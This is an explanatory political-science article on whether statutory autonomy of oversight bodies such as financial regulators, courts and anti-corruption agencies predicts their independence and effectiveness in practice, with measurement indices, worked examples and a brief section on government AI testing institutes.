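# Formal and practical independence of oversight bodies: does statutory autonomy predict effectiveness?

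## What independence and effectiveness mean for an oversight body

An oversight body is a public organisation whose job is to check, test or discipline a government or an industry. Examples include financial regulators, central banks, courts, anti-corruption commissions, election authorities and national auditors. Legislatures usually give these bodies some legal protection from ministers, because an auditor whom a minister can dismiss over a critical audit has a reason to be lenient. This protection works much better for some bodies than for others.

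A regulator's independence in practice can differ from its independence in law. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compares 16 European regulators on their legal independence and their independence from elected politicians in practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, seemed more independent in practice than on paper. Sweden's, Finansinspektionen, had strong legal protection that did not seem to carry over into practice.

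Later events complicate both placings. The German finance ministry supervises BaFin. *Independence Day for financial regulators in Europe?* (Langenbucher, 2021) compared five countries and found this arrangement almost nowhere else. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, ESMA (2020), the European Union's securities regulator, saw a heightened risk of ministry influence because BaFin had reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. Langenbucher notes that neither ESMA nor a parliamentary inquiry found concrete evidence that the ministry had tried to steer BaFin in the case. ESMA said in a statement, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), that BaFin's independence had improved by July 2024. In Sweden, the government sets tasks for FI in annual letters. International Monetary Fund (IMF) assessors Chumo and Carvalho (2023) judged in *Technical Note on Basel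 Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* that these letters could threaten FI's independence but were not a material concern at the time.

### Three terms

Formal independence, also called *de jure* independence or statutory autonomy, is the protection from political control that a body gets from the law that sets it up and governs it. A researcher can score it by reading that law.

Practical, or *de facto*, independence is how far a body actually decides without interference from politicians or from those it oversees. It is much harder to observe than formal independence. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) study only independence from politicians. They count both inducements and threats as interference, and they treat a body as less independent if it takes politicians' preferences into account at all. A regulator that guesses what the minister wants may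 never receive an instruction, so a clean record of ministerial conduct, such as the one in the Wirecard case, does not prove that the regulator was independent. Gilardi and Maggetti divide practical independence into a body's ability to form its own preferences and its freedom to act on them. An agency whose leaders share the industry's outlook lacks that ability, even if nobody obstructs its work.

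Effectiveness is how far a body achieves its purpose, such as lower inflation, more cases brought, or faults found and fixed. A body can be independent without being effective. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and in practice, employed more than 2,500 people and had strong powers. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up. In *How "independence" drives governance and form choices*, Mabbett, writing as an official of New Zealand's State Services Commission, warns that a body with too much independence can lose touch with the services it is supposed to influence and produce impractical advice.

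Effectiveness is also difficult to measure. A central bank with an inflation target has a fairly clear measure of success, but most regulators have several broad goals, and politicians, firms and consumers disagree about what good regulation is.

### From legal text to results

A statute can improve results only if its text changes how politicians and officials behave, their behaviour changes the body's decisions, and those decisions change outcomes.

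An oversight body can be more or less independent in practice than its statute suggests. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers meant for unexpected situations, not regular use. The statute then makes the body look less independent than it is. In other countries, politicians are accustomed to ignoring provisions they find onerous, so the statute makes the body look more independent than it is.

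*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) gives two arguments that independent behaviour leads to better decisions. The first is about expertise. An agency that can hire outside specialists and need not consult a generalist ministry should have better information. The second is about commitment. Politicians may promise stable rules and then, for example, cap prices to win votes. Investors who expect this stay away, which hurts the market even if the cap never comes. Officials with longer time horizons can make the promise believable. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty raise a serious objection to the expertise argument. They hold that expertise takes effort to acquire, and that only officials who care about policy and have secure tenure will make that effort, while others will use their freedom to slack.

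Outcomes depend on more than the regulator. Many European countries created telecoms regulators at about the same time as they opened the market to competition, so either change could have caused a later fall in prices.

A law could have a real effect at every stage and still correlate only weakly with the final outcome in a comparison of countries. Suppose that each stage depends only on the one before it and that the correlation at each of the three links is 0.5, which is respectable in social science. In a simple linear model, the correlation between the statute and the final outcome is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

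Most studies test only one link. Hanretty and Koop examine the step from statutory text to behaviour. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* finds that formal independence has a positive effect on the quality of competition authorities' work in 30 rich countries. Its quality ratings rest largely on expert opinion. This result connects the text to something close to decisions but leaves out the behaviour in between, and the paper cautions that its findings do not automatically apply to practical independence.

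### The usual legal guarantees

Lists of legal guarantees differ in detail but overlap heavily. This is true both of lists written for regulators and of those written for other bodies, such as IFES's *Autonomy and Accountability Framework*, which covers auditors, anti-corruption commissions and election authorities.

| Guarantee | Strong form | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Several actors must agree on the head | A minister installing an ally |
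| Term | Long and fixed, with staggered terms on a board | A new government replacing the leadership at once |
| Renewal | No second term | A head courting ministers to win reappointment |
| Dismissal | For-cause protection: removal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty | Removal as punishment for an unwelcome decision |
| Other posts | The head may hold no other government office | Conflicting loyalties |
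| Budget | Income that the executive does not control | Pressure through cuts, or the threat of them |
| Staffing and organisation | The body hires, sets pay and arranges its own departments | A ministry blocking or moving key staff |
| Overturning of decisions | No minister can reverse a decision | Political intervention in individual cases |
| Publication | The body can publish without government approval | Suppression of embarrassing findings |

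IFES's less familiar recommendations include a deadline for filling vacancies, because a government can otherwise disable a commission by leaving its seats empty. IFES also recommends immunity for official acts. FI has no explicit protection of that kind, according to Chumo and Carvalho, although Swedish law generally makes the state liable for its employees' errors.

Few oversight bodies have every formal protection of their independence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, as Langenbucher described it in 2021, had commissioners with staggered terms but depended on Congress for its funding.

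Combining the guarantees into a single score is complicated. Hanretty and Koop used a statistical model that estimates how sharply each provision separates agencies with strong statutes from agencies with weak ones. A rule on whether the head may hold other public offices scored 1.52, a fixed term for the head scored 1.16, and the source of funding scored only 0.13. They dropped the method of appointment because the answers either bore no relation to the other provisions or did not fall into a sensible order. These figures reflect which provisions tend to occur together in statutes, not how much each one restrains a minister. A budget cut may hurt a body badly even though the funding clause is only weakly related to the rest of its statute.

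### Independence from politicians and from industry

A regulator can lose its independence to the government or to the firms it regulates. Economists call the second outcome capture, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Most of the guarantees in the table are meant to limit political influence, and few would stop an official from favouring a future employer.

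Making an oversight body less dependent on politicians can make it more dependent on industry, and vice versa. Gilardi and Maggetti put this as a rule: "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters." A body that lives on industry fees is less vulnerable to the finance ministry but more vulnerable to a fall in fee income. A body that keeps its distance from ministers may also need the industry's information, and its support when politicians attack. A regulator with a minister's backing, by contrast, can risk offending a powerful company. Carrigan and Poole (2015) treat the design of a regulator as a trade-off, in which insulation from politics brings stability and deeper expertise but can raise the risk of capture.

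An oversight body can face pressure from government and industry at the same time. In 2016, the IMF warned that both might influence BaFin indirectly through the approval of its budget (quoted in Mack 2020). ESMA later also doubted BaFin's independence from both, since BaFin lacked information about its own employees' shareholdings. FI's position is similar. In 2021, about 84% of its funding came from the state budget. The state recovered that money through yearly fees on supervised firms, but the government decided how much FI could spend. Staff turnover that year was about 19%, and most of those who left went to work for regulated credit institutions, which often paid much more.

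### Two explanations of practical independence

The statutory explanation holds that legal guarantees make a body act independently. In its strongest form, it holds that these guarantees make interference harder even if politicians don't obey every law. A minister who can dismiss a regulator at will needs only to hint at dismissal. If the law requires stated reasons, the minister must invent a pretext, defend it in court or ask parliament to amend the statute, and each of these takes time and attracts attention. Officials know this and act more boldly from the start. The explanation also has a practical appeal, which Hanretty and Koop stress, because legislators can rewrite a statute, whereas nobody has a simple method for strengthening the rule of law.

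The constituency explanation starts from the fact that a statute cannot enforce itself. A government with a majority can amend it, and even without one, a government can delay appointments or cut the budget without breaking the law. On this view, an external constituency protects the body from interference. This is a group outside the body, such as courts, media, legislators, professionals or voters, that can impose consequences for interference. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter traced the independence of some US agencies in the decades around 1900 to the reputations their officials built across broad and diverse networks. New Zealand's Ombudsman, who has investigated complaints about official decisions since 1962, is a more recent case. Mabbett describes the office as having "earned independence", which brought it a wider remit and more money over the years. If that is right, strong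 legal powers can result from a body's standing as well as contribute to it.

Peer organisations abroad may play the same role. Gilardi and Maggetti report that the regulators most independent from industry in practice were also the most active in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise and potential allies.

The two explanations overlap at the courts, because for-cause protection means little unless a judge will enforce it, and a judge can enforce it only if it is in the law. The informative cases are therefore those in which a body has legal protection or strong support, but not both. If the statutory explanation is right, a body that loses its legal protection should become more compliant even while its supporters remain loyal, and a strong statute should help a body with few supporters. If the constituency explanation is right, the first body should change little, and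 the statute should do little to help the second.

Simple comparisons between countries can mislead because countries do not adopt strong statutes at random. Gilardi's research, which he and Maggetti summarise, found more formal independence in countries with fewer veto players (actors who must agree before a policy or law can change), where a government can most easily interfere. If legislatures write the strongest guarantees where the risk of interference is greatest, the guarantees will look less useful than they are.

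### AI testing bodies

Since 2023 several governments have set up a new kind of oversight body, often called an AI safety institute, to evaluate advanced AI models. Staff test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. The two main examples are the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, became CAISI in 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both belong to the executive and rely on it for their budgets. They also need the cooperation of the companies whose products they examine, above all for pre-release access, which lets them test a model before the public can use it. A bank supervisor can normally demand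 a bank's records, but an AI testing body that depends on a developer's consent has to consider whether publishing a damaging result will affect its access to the next model.

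## Theory: why governments respect or override a watchdog

Governments can weaken most oversight bodies without breaking the law, so a theory of practical independence has to explain why they so often don't. According to the statutory explanation, governments benefit from limiting their own power, and the laws that limit it are hard to undo. The constituency explanation is that governments hold back because other people would punish them for interfering.

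### Promises and the temptation to break them

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, retells a 1977 example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. Some people doubt this and build anyway. Once the houses are standing, the government would rather protect them than let them flood, so it pays for the defences. Its preferences are time-inconsistent, because it means the promise when it makes it but later wants to break it.

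The same temptation makes investors doubt promises of stable regulation. The problem is worst in utilities, because a company cannot move the cables it has laid, so the government can raise its taxes with little fear of driving it away. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that a government can make such promises credible by handing the decisions to an agency it does not directly control.

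If credibility is the motive, statutes should grant regulators the most independence where investors have the most to lose. Gilardi scored the formal independence of 106 regulators in 17 countries from 0 to 1. Utility regulators scored on average about twice as high as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. The prediction holds only loosely, since Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator only 0.44.

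These scores record what legislators wrote, and the argument explains less well what happens after the law is passed. A government may be tempted to break its promise to leave a regulator alone, just as it may be tempted to break the promise about flood defences. Perhaps it keeps its promise because it will need investors again and they will remember a breach, but in that case an external constituency is enforcing the promise.

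### Blame and successors

A government may also leave a regulator alone because it wants someone else to answer for unpopular decisions, an idea that Hanretty and Koop trace to the political scientist Morris Fiorina. Ministers can blame an agency for a rise in electricity prices only while voters believe that the agency decided it. This gives ministers a reason to avoid open interference but not secret interference, because a minister who privately steers the agency gets the preferred decision and can still blame the agency for it. The theory also applies only to decisions that ministers are glad to disown, so it gives them no reason to tolerate an anti-corruption commission that is investigating their own party.

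Other politicians write strong statutes to bind their opponents. Ministers who expect to lose the next election can place policy with an independent agency, where the next government will find it harder to change. Gilardi quotes an account of British telecoms reform in which Conservative leaders wanted regulators that Labour could not easily capture. The statute also binds the party that wrote it, so it suits a party that expects a long spell out of office better than one that expects to return quickly. In a formal model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, electorally weak groups that happen to be in power are the most likely to insulate policy.

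But the next government didn't make the promise, so it needs its own reason to keep it. One possible reason is fear of retaliation. Parties that expect to alternate in office can each leave the courts alone as long as the other does, while a party that expects to govern for decades has little retaliation to fear. *Conventions of Agency Independence* (Vermeule 2013) cites models in which mutual restraint sustains judicial independence, provided that the parties dislike risk and think far enough ahead.

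Together with de Figueiredo's result, this counts against the statutory explanation. A weak party that rarely governs has the strongest motive to write protections when it does, but those protections may then depend on a dominant party with the least motive to respect them.

### Laws that are hard to change

When several veto players must agree before a law can change, a government that dislikes a regulator may be unable to repeal the regulator's guarantees of independence. Hanretty and Koop extend the argument to actions short of legislation. In a coalition, a minister may need the cabinet's consent to punish a regulator, and a partner that objects can threaten to bring the government down. Any disagreement over the proposed change is enough, even if the partner does not care about the regulator.

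Scholars disagree about how veto players affect the decision to create an independent agency. Some researchers on central banks see them as a precondition, because an agency's independence is not credible if parliament can easily revoke it. Some researchers on utility regulation see them as a substitute, because a government's promises are already believable where policy is hard to change. Gilardi found that regulators have less statutory independence in countries with many veto players, which supports the second view.

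Yet the same veto players should make interference harder, so practical independence may be high where formal independence is low. Hanretty and Koop found that in Western Europe the number of veto players mattered alongside the statute.

Veto players protect a body only against acts that need their agreement, not against informal pressure such as a private phone call. Where several actors must approve a new head, a government that wants a weak body can let them deadlock and leave the post vacant.

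### Reputation and networks of support

Formal models of delegation usually begin with politicians who design an agency and decide how much discretion to give it. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon object in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* that most agencies already exist when politicians write a new law, and can influence the law's terms. They build on Daniel Carpenter's work on early US agencies, in which discretion is only a small part of autonomy.

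Carpenter calls an agency autonomous if it acts on its own wishes over a long period and politicians, interest groups and courts don't stop it. It must have goals that differ from those of politicians and interest groups, and the skill to act on them. It must also convince a varied network of citizens and politicians that it does something valuable that no other body can do. Politicians who attack such an agency lose support among voters. Over time, the agency may change what voters and politicians want.

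Caughey and colleagues point out that a regulator that ministers never overrule may be independent or may simply do what they want. Carpenter's theory adds a third possibility, that the regulator has won the ministers over.

Caughey and colleagues doubt that Carpenter's conditions apply outside the period he studied, and they stress that reputations are fragile. They cite the US Army's Corps of Topographical Engineers, which gained influence in the early 19th century by managing information about little-known territories, but lost that influence when the political mood changed. A statute may matter most when a body loses its supporters, because the statute remains in force.

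### Courts and a public that punishes defiance

Courts control neither money nor soldiers, so they depend on others to carry out their rulings. Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, shows how easily politicians can evade those rulings. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down the one-house legislative veto, which let a single chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision. Over the next decade Congress passed more than 200 new statutes containing some form of legislative veto. In 1992 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a fixed subsidy for political parties, and parliament replaced it with a bonus on each party's first five million votes, which had much the same effect.

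Vanberg argues that governments obey courts because voters may punish defiance. This requires the public to support the court and be able to see what the government is doing. *No Public, No Power?* (Sternberg 2019) accepts both conditions but argues that some courts lack the necessary support. It contrasts the German court, which has strong public backing, with the less popular French Constitutional Council.

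A German case from 1995 shows that a government may defy a ruling in full public view when much of the public is on its side. The Constitutional Court ruled against a Bavarian regulation that required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. Bavaria's premier openly vowed that the crucifixes would stay. More than 30,000 people demonstrated against the ruling, and a campaign collected over 700,000 signatures. Bavaria then passed a law that still required the crucifixes, although it told head teachers to seek a compromise with parents who objected.

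Most rulings attract far less attention, and even a popular court cannot expect voters to defend a ruling they have never heard of. In *Give them the word, they sharpen the sword*, Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) argue that visibility is a matter of degree and that judges can influence it through their writing. They examined 202 of the German court's decisions from 2009 to 2017. The court issued press releases for 171 of them, but newspapers reported on only 73, or about 36% of the 202.

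Sternberg found that the German and French courts adapted the language of their decisions to the risk of noncompliance. Vague wording can hide likely noncompliance from the public. But a court that softens a ruling because it expects the government to evade it has lost some of its practical independence before the government acts.

Xu and Xu (2023), in *Differential public support and the independence of anti-corruption agencies*, apply the argument beyond courts. They propose that an anti-corruption agency gains protection when citizens distrust the rest of the government, and find support for this in Hong Kong. Foreign donors can also protect an agency. Xu and Xu mention that a US grant helped deter Lithuania's parliament from tampering with its anti-corruption service, because the money depended on the service staying independent.

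Engst and Gschwend presented people in nine European countries with hypothetical judicial reforms and found consistent support for independent courts, but polarisation and declining trust can weaken that support.

### Unwritten rules

Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argues that for-cause protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. The statutes of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave commissioners fixed terms but no express for-cause protection, yet lawyers and politicians treated both agencies as independent. Members of the Federal Reserve's board had for-cause protection. The chair had none in that role, but no president had formally dismissed a chair when Vermeule wrote.

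The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between unions and employers, was the reverse case. The law explicitly protected its members from removal without cause, and Congress expected them to be non-partisan. But they tended to vote with the party of the president who appointed them, and the board's rulings shifted between favoring unions and favoring employers as administrations changed.

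Vermeule attributes the difference to conventions, meaning regular patterns of political behaviour that people follow from a sense of obligation. The US president's pardon of a turkey every Thanksgiving is only a habit, because nobody would punish a president who skipped it. Many people would, however, see dismissing the Federal Reserve's chair over interest rates as breaking an unwritten rule. A president might hold back because dismissal seemed wrong, or from fear of the consequences.

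The Senate is one source of those consequences. Congress often fails to punish presidents because it must first agree on some action. But a president who dismisses the chair needs the Senate to confirm a successor, so senators can retaliate by not confirming one.

President Reagan met this kind of resistance in 1983 after dismissing three members of the US Commission on Civil Rights, whose statute gave them neither fixed terms nor for-cause protection. The members refused to leave, and Reagan could not get the replacements confirmed. The eventual compromise let Congress appoint half of the commissioners and gave all of them statutory for-cause protection, which had previously been only a convention.

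Vermeule's theory of conventions is hard to refute. By some accounts, Reagan's aides quietly pushed Paul Volcker out of the Federal Reserve in 1987, which Volcker denied. Vermeule counts even this as support, since the aides would have had to work behind the scenes. If both restraint and hidden pressure by a president confirm a convention, researchers need evidence that the convention existed before the conflict began.

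The labour board is also fairly weak evidence against statutes. For-cause protection is meant to prevent dismissals, but presidents influenced the board mainly through appointments, which its statute left them free to make. The example shows that one guarantee is not enough, but stricter statutory rules on appointments might have worked better. Vermeule's account also predates the US Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

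### When interference pays: an illustration

A simple model shows how law and outside support might work together. Suppose a government would gain *G* by removing an auditor who is about to publish a damaging report, and would lose *C* if punished for it. It removes the auditor if *G* is greater than *p* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that someone notices and punishes it.

That chance is *p* = *r* × *s*, where *r* is the chance that an attentive outsider could recognise the removal as interference, and *s* is the chance that someone is paying attention and is able and willing to punish it.

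A statute mainly raises *r*. If ministers may dismiss the auditor at will, they can describe the removal as a routine change. If the law allows dismissal only for neglect of duty and they cannot point to any, anyone who looks can see the breach. External constituencies supply *s*.

The table sets *G* at 10 and *C* at 50, so the government holds back only when the expected cost is above 10.

| Body | Statute | *r* | *s* | Expected cost | Does the government interfere? |
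|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with active supporters | Weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Auditor with active supporters | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | No |
| Obscure auditor | Weak | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Obscure auditor | Strong | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2 | Yes |
| Famous central bank | Weak | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22.5 | No |
| Famous central bank | Strong | 0.95 | 0.5 | 23.75 | No |

The strong statute adds 15 to the political penalty for attacking the auditor with supporters but only 1.5 for the obscure one. Hardly anyone is watching the obscure auditor, so even a blatant breach goes unpunished. The central bank resembles Vermeule's examples in that everyone would recognise the dismissal of its head as interference even without a law, so the statute adds very little.

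For the two auditors, law and outside support are complements, because each deters the government more when the other is strong. Under the weak statute, even supporters who were certain to punish the government would raise its expected loss only to 10, which equals its gain. Under the strong statute, the expected loss exceeds the gain whenever *s* is above 0.25.

The size of the gain matters too. If the report would expose the prime minister, *G* might be 25, and even the auditor with supporters and a strong statute would not be safe. But high stakes may also attract more attention, which would raise *s*.

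### Why courts belong to both explanations

The illustration probably understates what a statute can do for an obscure body. Dismissed officials always know they have been dismissed, and for-cause protection can give them grounds to sue. A judge may then order a remedy even if no newspaper covers the case. The law in effect gives the auditor a supporter, so it raises *s* as well as *r*.

Legal protection still depends on the government obeying the judge, which brings back Vanberg's problem. Hanretty and Koop expect regulators to be more independent where the rule of law is strong. They reason that politicians who are used to accepting court decisions will also tolerate other bodies that act somewhat like courts. If so, the same clause should protect officials better where governments obey judges than where they routinely ignore them.

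Courts can also strengthen unwritten protections. Vermeule argues that judges should not enforce a convention directly but may take it into account when interpreting a statute. A ruling can settle whether the convention exists, which helps legislators and voters recognise a breach. In 2010, for example, the US Supreme Court decided a case on the understanding that SEC commissioners had for-cause protection, although their statute did not provide it.

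### When supporters distort a body's work

Any ally that helps an oversight body resist ministers could also capture it. Caughey and colleagues cite the political scientist Theodore Lowi's "iron triangles", which are closed alliances among an agency, its clients and a congressional committee.

Hanretty and Koop discuss a related finding by Martino Maggetti that regulators were more independent in economies where business and government have close ties, the opposite of what he had expected. One explanation is that dependence on industry helped these regulators resist politicians.

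Carpenter argues that a broad coalition protects an agency from this danger, because supporters who disagree with one another will struggle to control it. Vermeule's comparison of US agencies is consistent with this argument. The SEC and FCC deal with so many different interests that a firm cannot always tell which decisions will help it. At the labour board, unions often lost whatever employers won, so both sides had strong reason to fight over appointments.

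Broad public support can cause different problems, even for an agency that is entirely independent of ministers. An anti-corruption agency that depends on its popularity may pursue famous suspects and neglect duller but costlier frauds. Xu and Xu found that people in Hong Kong who thought the government lacked integrity were willing to tolerate abuses of power by the anti-corruption commission.

### What the explanations predict

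If law and support are complements, the evidence should differ from what either explanation predicts alone.

| Situation | Statutory explanation | Constituency explanation | Law and support as complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong statute, few supporters | Body acts independently | Body complies with the government | Body complies, unless courts protect it |
| Weak statute, many supporters | Body complies | Body acts independently | Body acts independently only if interference is obvious without a law |
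| Legal protection goes, supporters stay | Independence falls | Little changes | Independence falls, unless a clear convention remains |
| Supporters leave, statute stays | Little changes | Independence falls | Independence falls, unless courts protect it |

Averages across many bodies could hide this pattern. In the illustration, the statute changes the government's decision for one body and makes no difference for the other two, so a study that pooled all three would find a modest average effect. Researchers can look for the pattern by testing whether statutes work better where courts are stronger or the press is freer.

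A strong statute and an attentive public should also change how a government interferes, giving it good reason to leave posts vacant, cut budgets or apply private pressure instead of openly dismissing agency heads. Measures based on how often agency heads lose their jobs would miss much of this interference, and so could make strong statutes look more effective than they are.

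## Statistical studies of regulators in Western Europe

To test whether strong statutes make regulators act independently, researchers need to score both the independence each regulator has in law and how independently it behaves. Studies of Western European regulators reached different conclusions partly because researchers measured behaviour in different ways.

### Turning a statute into a number

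Gilardi's index has five parts: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board members, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each answer to a question about the statute has a fixed score between 0 and 1. The score for each part is the average of its answers' scores, and the five parts count equally towards the total.

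Suppose the statute of an invented regulator says the following about its head.

| Question about the head | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the term? | Five years | 0.60 |
| Who makes the appointment? | The government collectively | 0.25 |
| Is dismissal possible? | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| May the head hold other government office? | No | 1.00 |
| Is the appointment renewable? | Once | 0.50 |
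| Must the head be independent? | The law does not require it | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.50 |

If the board also scores 0.50, relations with government and parliament 0.67, finances and organisation 0.46, and powers 1, the regulator's overall score is 0.63. Gilardi's 106 real cases ranged from 0 to 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly.

Now suppose the legislature limits the invented regulator to giving advice. Its total falls to 0.43, although ministers can interfere with it no more easily than before. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object that indices like this one confuse independence with power. An agency with few powers may still be quite free to decide how to use them.

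They also question the fixed points that Gilardi's index assigns to legal provisions. The index treats the step from no renewal to one renewal as equal to the step from one renewal to several, but a head who has already served two terms may not want a third. It also gives the same points to a law that lets board members hold government office and to a law that does not mention the subject, although legislators may have left out the ban because they thought it was obvious.

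Hanretty and Koop based their own index on a method from educational testing. In an exam, only strong students answer a hard question correctly, and a useful question separates strong students from weak ones. The index treats regulators as the students and legal provisions as the questions, and uses the pattern of survey answers from 175 agencies worldwide to determine how much each provision counts. Full control over internal organisation and a term of more than six years for the head were among the hardest provisions for an agency to get. An agency whose statute has no clause on dismissal may have more formal independence overall than one with a weak clause.

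Hanretty and Koop dropped the two questions on appointments. They also dropped one on reporting to the legislature and one on whether the agency shares its powers, because neither fitted the pattern. Leaving out appointments is a serious omission if governments influence agencies mainly by choosing who runs them. Hanretty and Koop accept that the method of appointment may still affect practical independence.

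### Asking how regulators behave

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, scored 16 regulators on their practical independence from politicians and from industry. Gilardi and Maggetti explain that the indicators for independence from politicians cover appointees' party ties, how often people move between the agency and politics, how often the two sides are in contact, and how much politicians influence the agency's budget, organisation and regulatory work. The indicators for independence from industry are similar and include board members' outside professional activities.

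These indicators are close to what practical independence means, but some are ambiguous. A regulator who meets the minister every week may be taking orders or giving advice. Collecting comparable answers also takes so much work that few researchers could do it for many agencies.

Ingold, Varone and Stokman (2013), in *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies*, surveyed the other organisations in a sector as well as the regulator. Each organisation reported whose decisions it influenced, who influenced its own, and which three organisations were the most important. They measured an organisation's reputation as the share of respondents who named it among the top three.

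In their worked example, a regulator has a reputation of 0.8, and three organisations with reputations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 influence it. The four reputations add up to 2.1, and the three organisations account for 1.3 of that, so the constraint on the regulator is 1.3 ÷ 2.1, or 0.62. The same calculation for each organisation that the regulator influences gives the regulator's impact on others, which totals 0.75. Its net independence is 0.75 − 0.62, or 0.13.

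They then applied the method to ComCom, Switzerland's telecoms regulator, using replies from 25 of the 31 organisations they surveyed.

| ComCom's relationship with | Its impact on them | Their constraint on it | Net independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected authorities | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Telecoms companies | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Other regulators and courts | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Total | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

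The bottom row of relationships is the most useful because indices of formal independence mostly ignore other regulators. For example, ComCom favoured a merger between the operators Sunrise and Orange, but the competition authority blocked it.

The net score is less convincing because it again confuses independence with power. Most of ComCom's positive total comes from its impact on the companies it regulates, which any regulator with real powers would have. The constraint figure suggests less independence, since other organisations account for 84% of the influence on ComCom's decisions. A study of one agency also cannot show whether better statutes lead to more independent behaviour. Ingold and colleagues present their method for others to use in comparisons across countries and sectors.

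### Turnover and vulnerability

Hanretty and Koop (2012) used two proxies for practical independence, both taken from central bank research, to cover many more agencies. Turnover is 1 divided by the average number of years that an agency's heads serve. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that are followed within six months by a change of agency head. Hanretty and Koop count any election, change of prime minister or change in the governing parties as a change of government.

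Suppose an agency opened in January 2000, and its first three heads left at the end of June 2004, June 2010 and December 2014. They served 4.5, 6 and 4.5 years, an average of five, so turnover is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. New governments took office in March 2004, November 2006, April 2010 and February 2013. The agency changed its head within six months of two of these four changes, so vulnerability is 0.50. The averages in Hanretty and Koop's data were 0.19 for turnover and 0.09 for vulnerability. The hypothetical agency's turnover is therefore about average, but its vulnerability is far above average, which may indicate political interference.

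Hanretty and Koop put the two proxies on a common scale, average them and subtract the result from 1, so that a higher score means more independence. The average agency scores 1, and real agencies' scores range from −2.03 to 1.88. The table shows the results of using their method on the invented agency and two variations of it.

| Invented agency | Turnover | Vulnerability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
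| As described above | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| The second head leaves five months later | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| One obedient head serves all 15 years | 0.07 | 0 | 1.8 |

In the second row, the agency looks much more independent if the minister waits a few more months before replacing its head. In the third row, a head who does whatever each government wants gets almost the highest score in the sample.

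The proxies pick up some real interference. After Greece's 2004 election, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. But most of the political departures that Hanretty and Koop describe were refusals to reappoint a head, and these can come years after an election. Britain's Labour government, which took office in 1997, declined three years later to reappoint Bridgeman as head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers said the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries. Departures this long after an election raise measured turnover but not measured vulnerability.

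Hanretty and Koop acknowledge the problem of obedient heads but argue that it rarely arose among the 321 heads in their data. Only 26 had served 12 years or more, and 18 of these led agencies with no vulnerability. The longest-serving, Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental agency, successfully opposed one government's plan to dam a river and later served under two conservative governments. Hanretty and Koop add that their turnover measure correlates at 0.67 with Maggetti's figures on heads who left well before their terms ended, which suggests that the measure reflects more than national habits about how long people stay in a job.

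This defence only partly succeeds. Someone who obeyed every government would also survive every election, and so would have the same vulnerability of zero as Paulsson. Obedience can also affect the figures long before 12 years have passed, such as when a compliant head wins a second five-year term. Maggetti's figures on early departures have the same limitation.

Agency heads with weak legal protection may keep their jobs because they are more obedient. Their agencies would then look more independent than they are, and the benefits of a strong statute would look too small. This would counteract the opposite bias, which arises when politicians respond to a strong statute by pressuring agency heads privately instead of dismissing them.

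Some of the link between statutes and turnover may also be mechanical, because a law that sets long terms lowers turnover even if no politician wants to interfere. Hanretty and Koop reply that only a few of the provisions in their index concern the appointment and dismissal of heads, and that many heads leave early anyway. A ban on second terms has the opposite effect, because it counts as strong protection but forces heads out.

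### Does the law predict behaviour?

Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for practical independence. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each agency from 0 to 1 on how far it belongs to groups such as "independent in law" and "independent in practice". Formal independence would be necessary if no agency scored higher in practice than in law, and sufficient if no agency scored lower. Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent in practice than in law, and the Dutch telecoms regulator seemed less.

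Gilardi and Maggetti also fitted a straight line to the scores of the 16 regulators:

practical independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

An agency that went from no legal protection to full protection would gain an estimated 0.37 in practical independence, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 1.29 (standard error 0.43). The true effect could therefore be large and positive, large and negative, or zero. Formal independence accounts for only 5% of the variation in practical independence.

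Other factors, such as activity in European networks and an agency's age, seemed to matter more. Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians. The combination of a strong statute and several veto players was also associated with independence from politicians, which fits the idea that law and outside support complement each other. However, sixteen agencies are too few to establish a pattern this specific.

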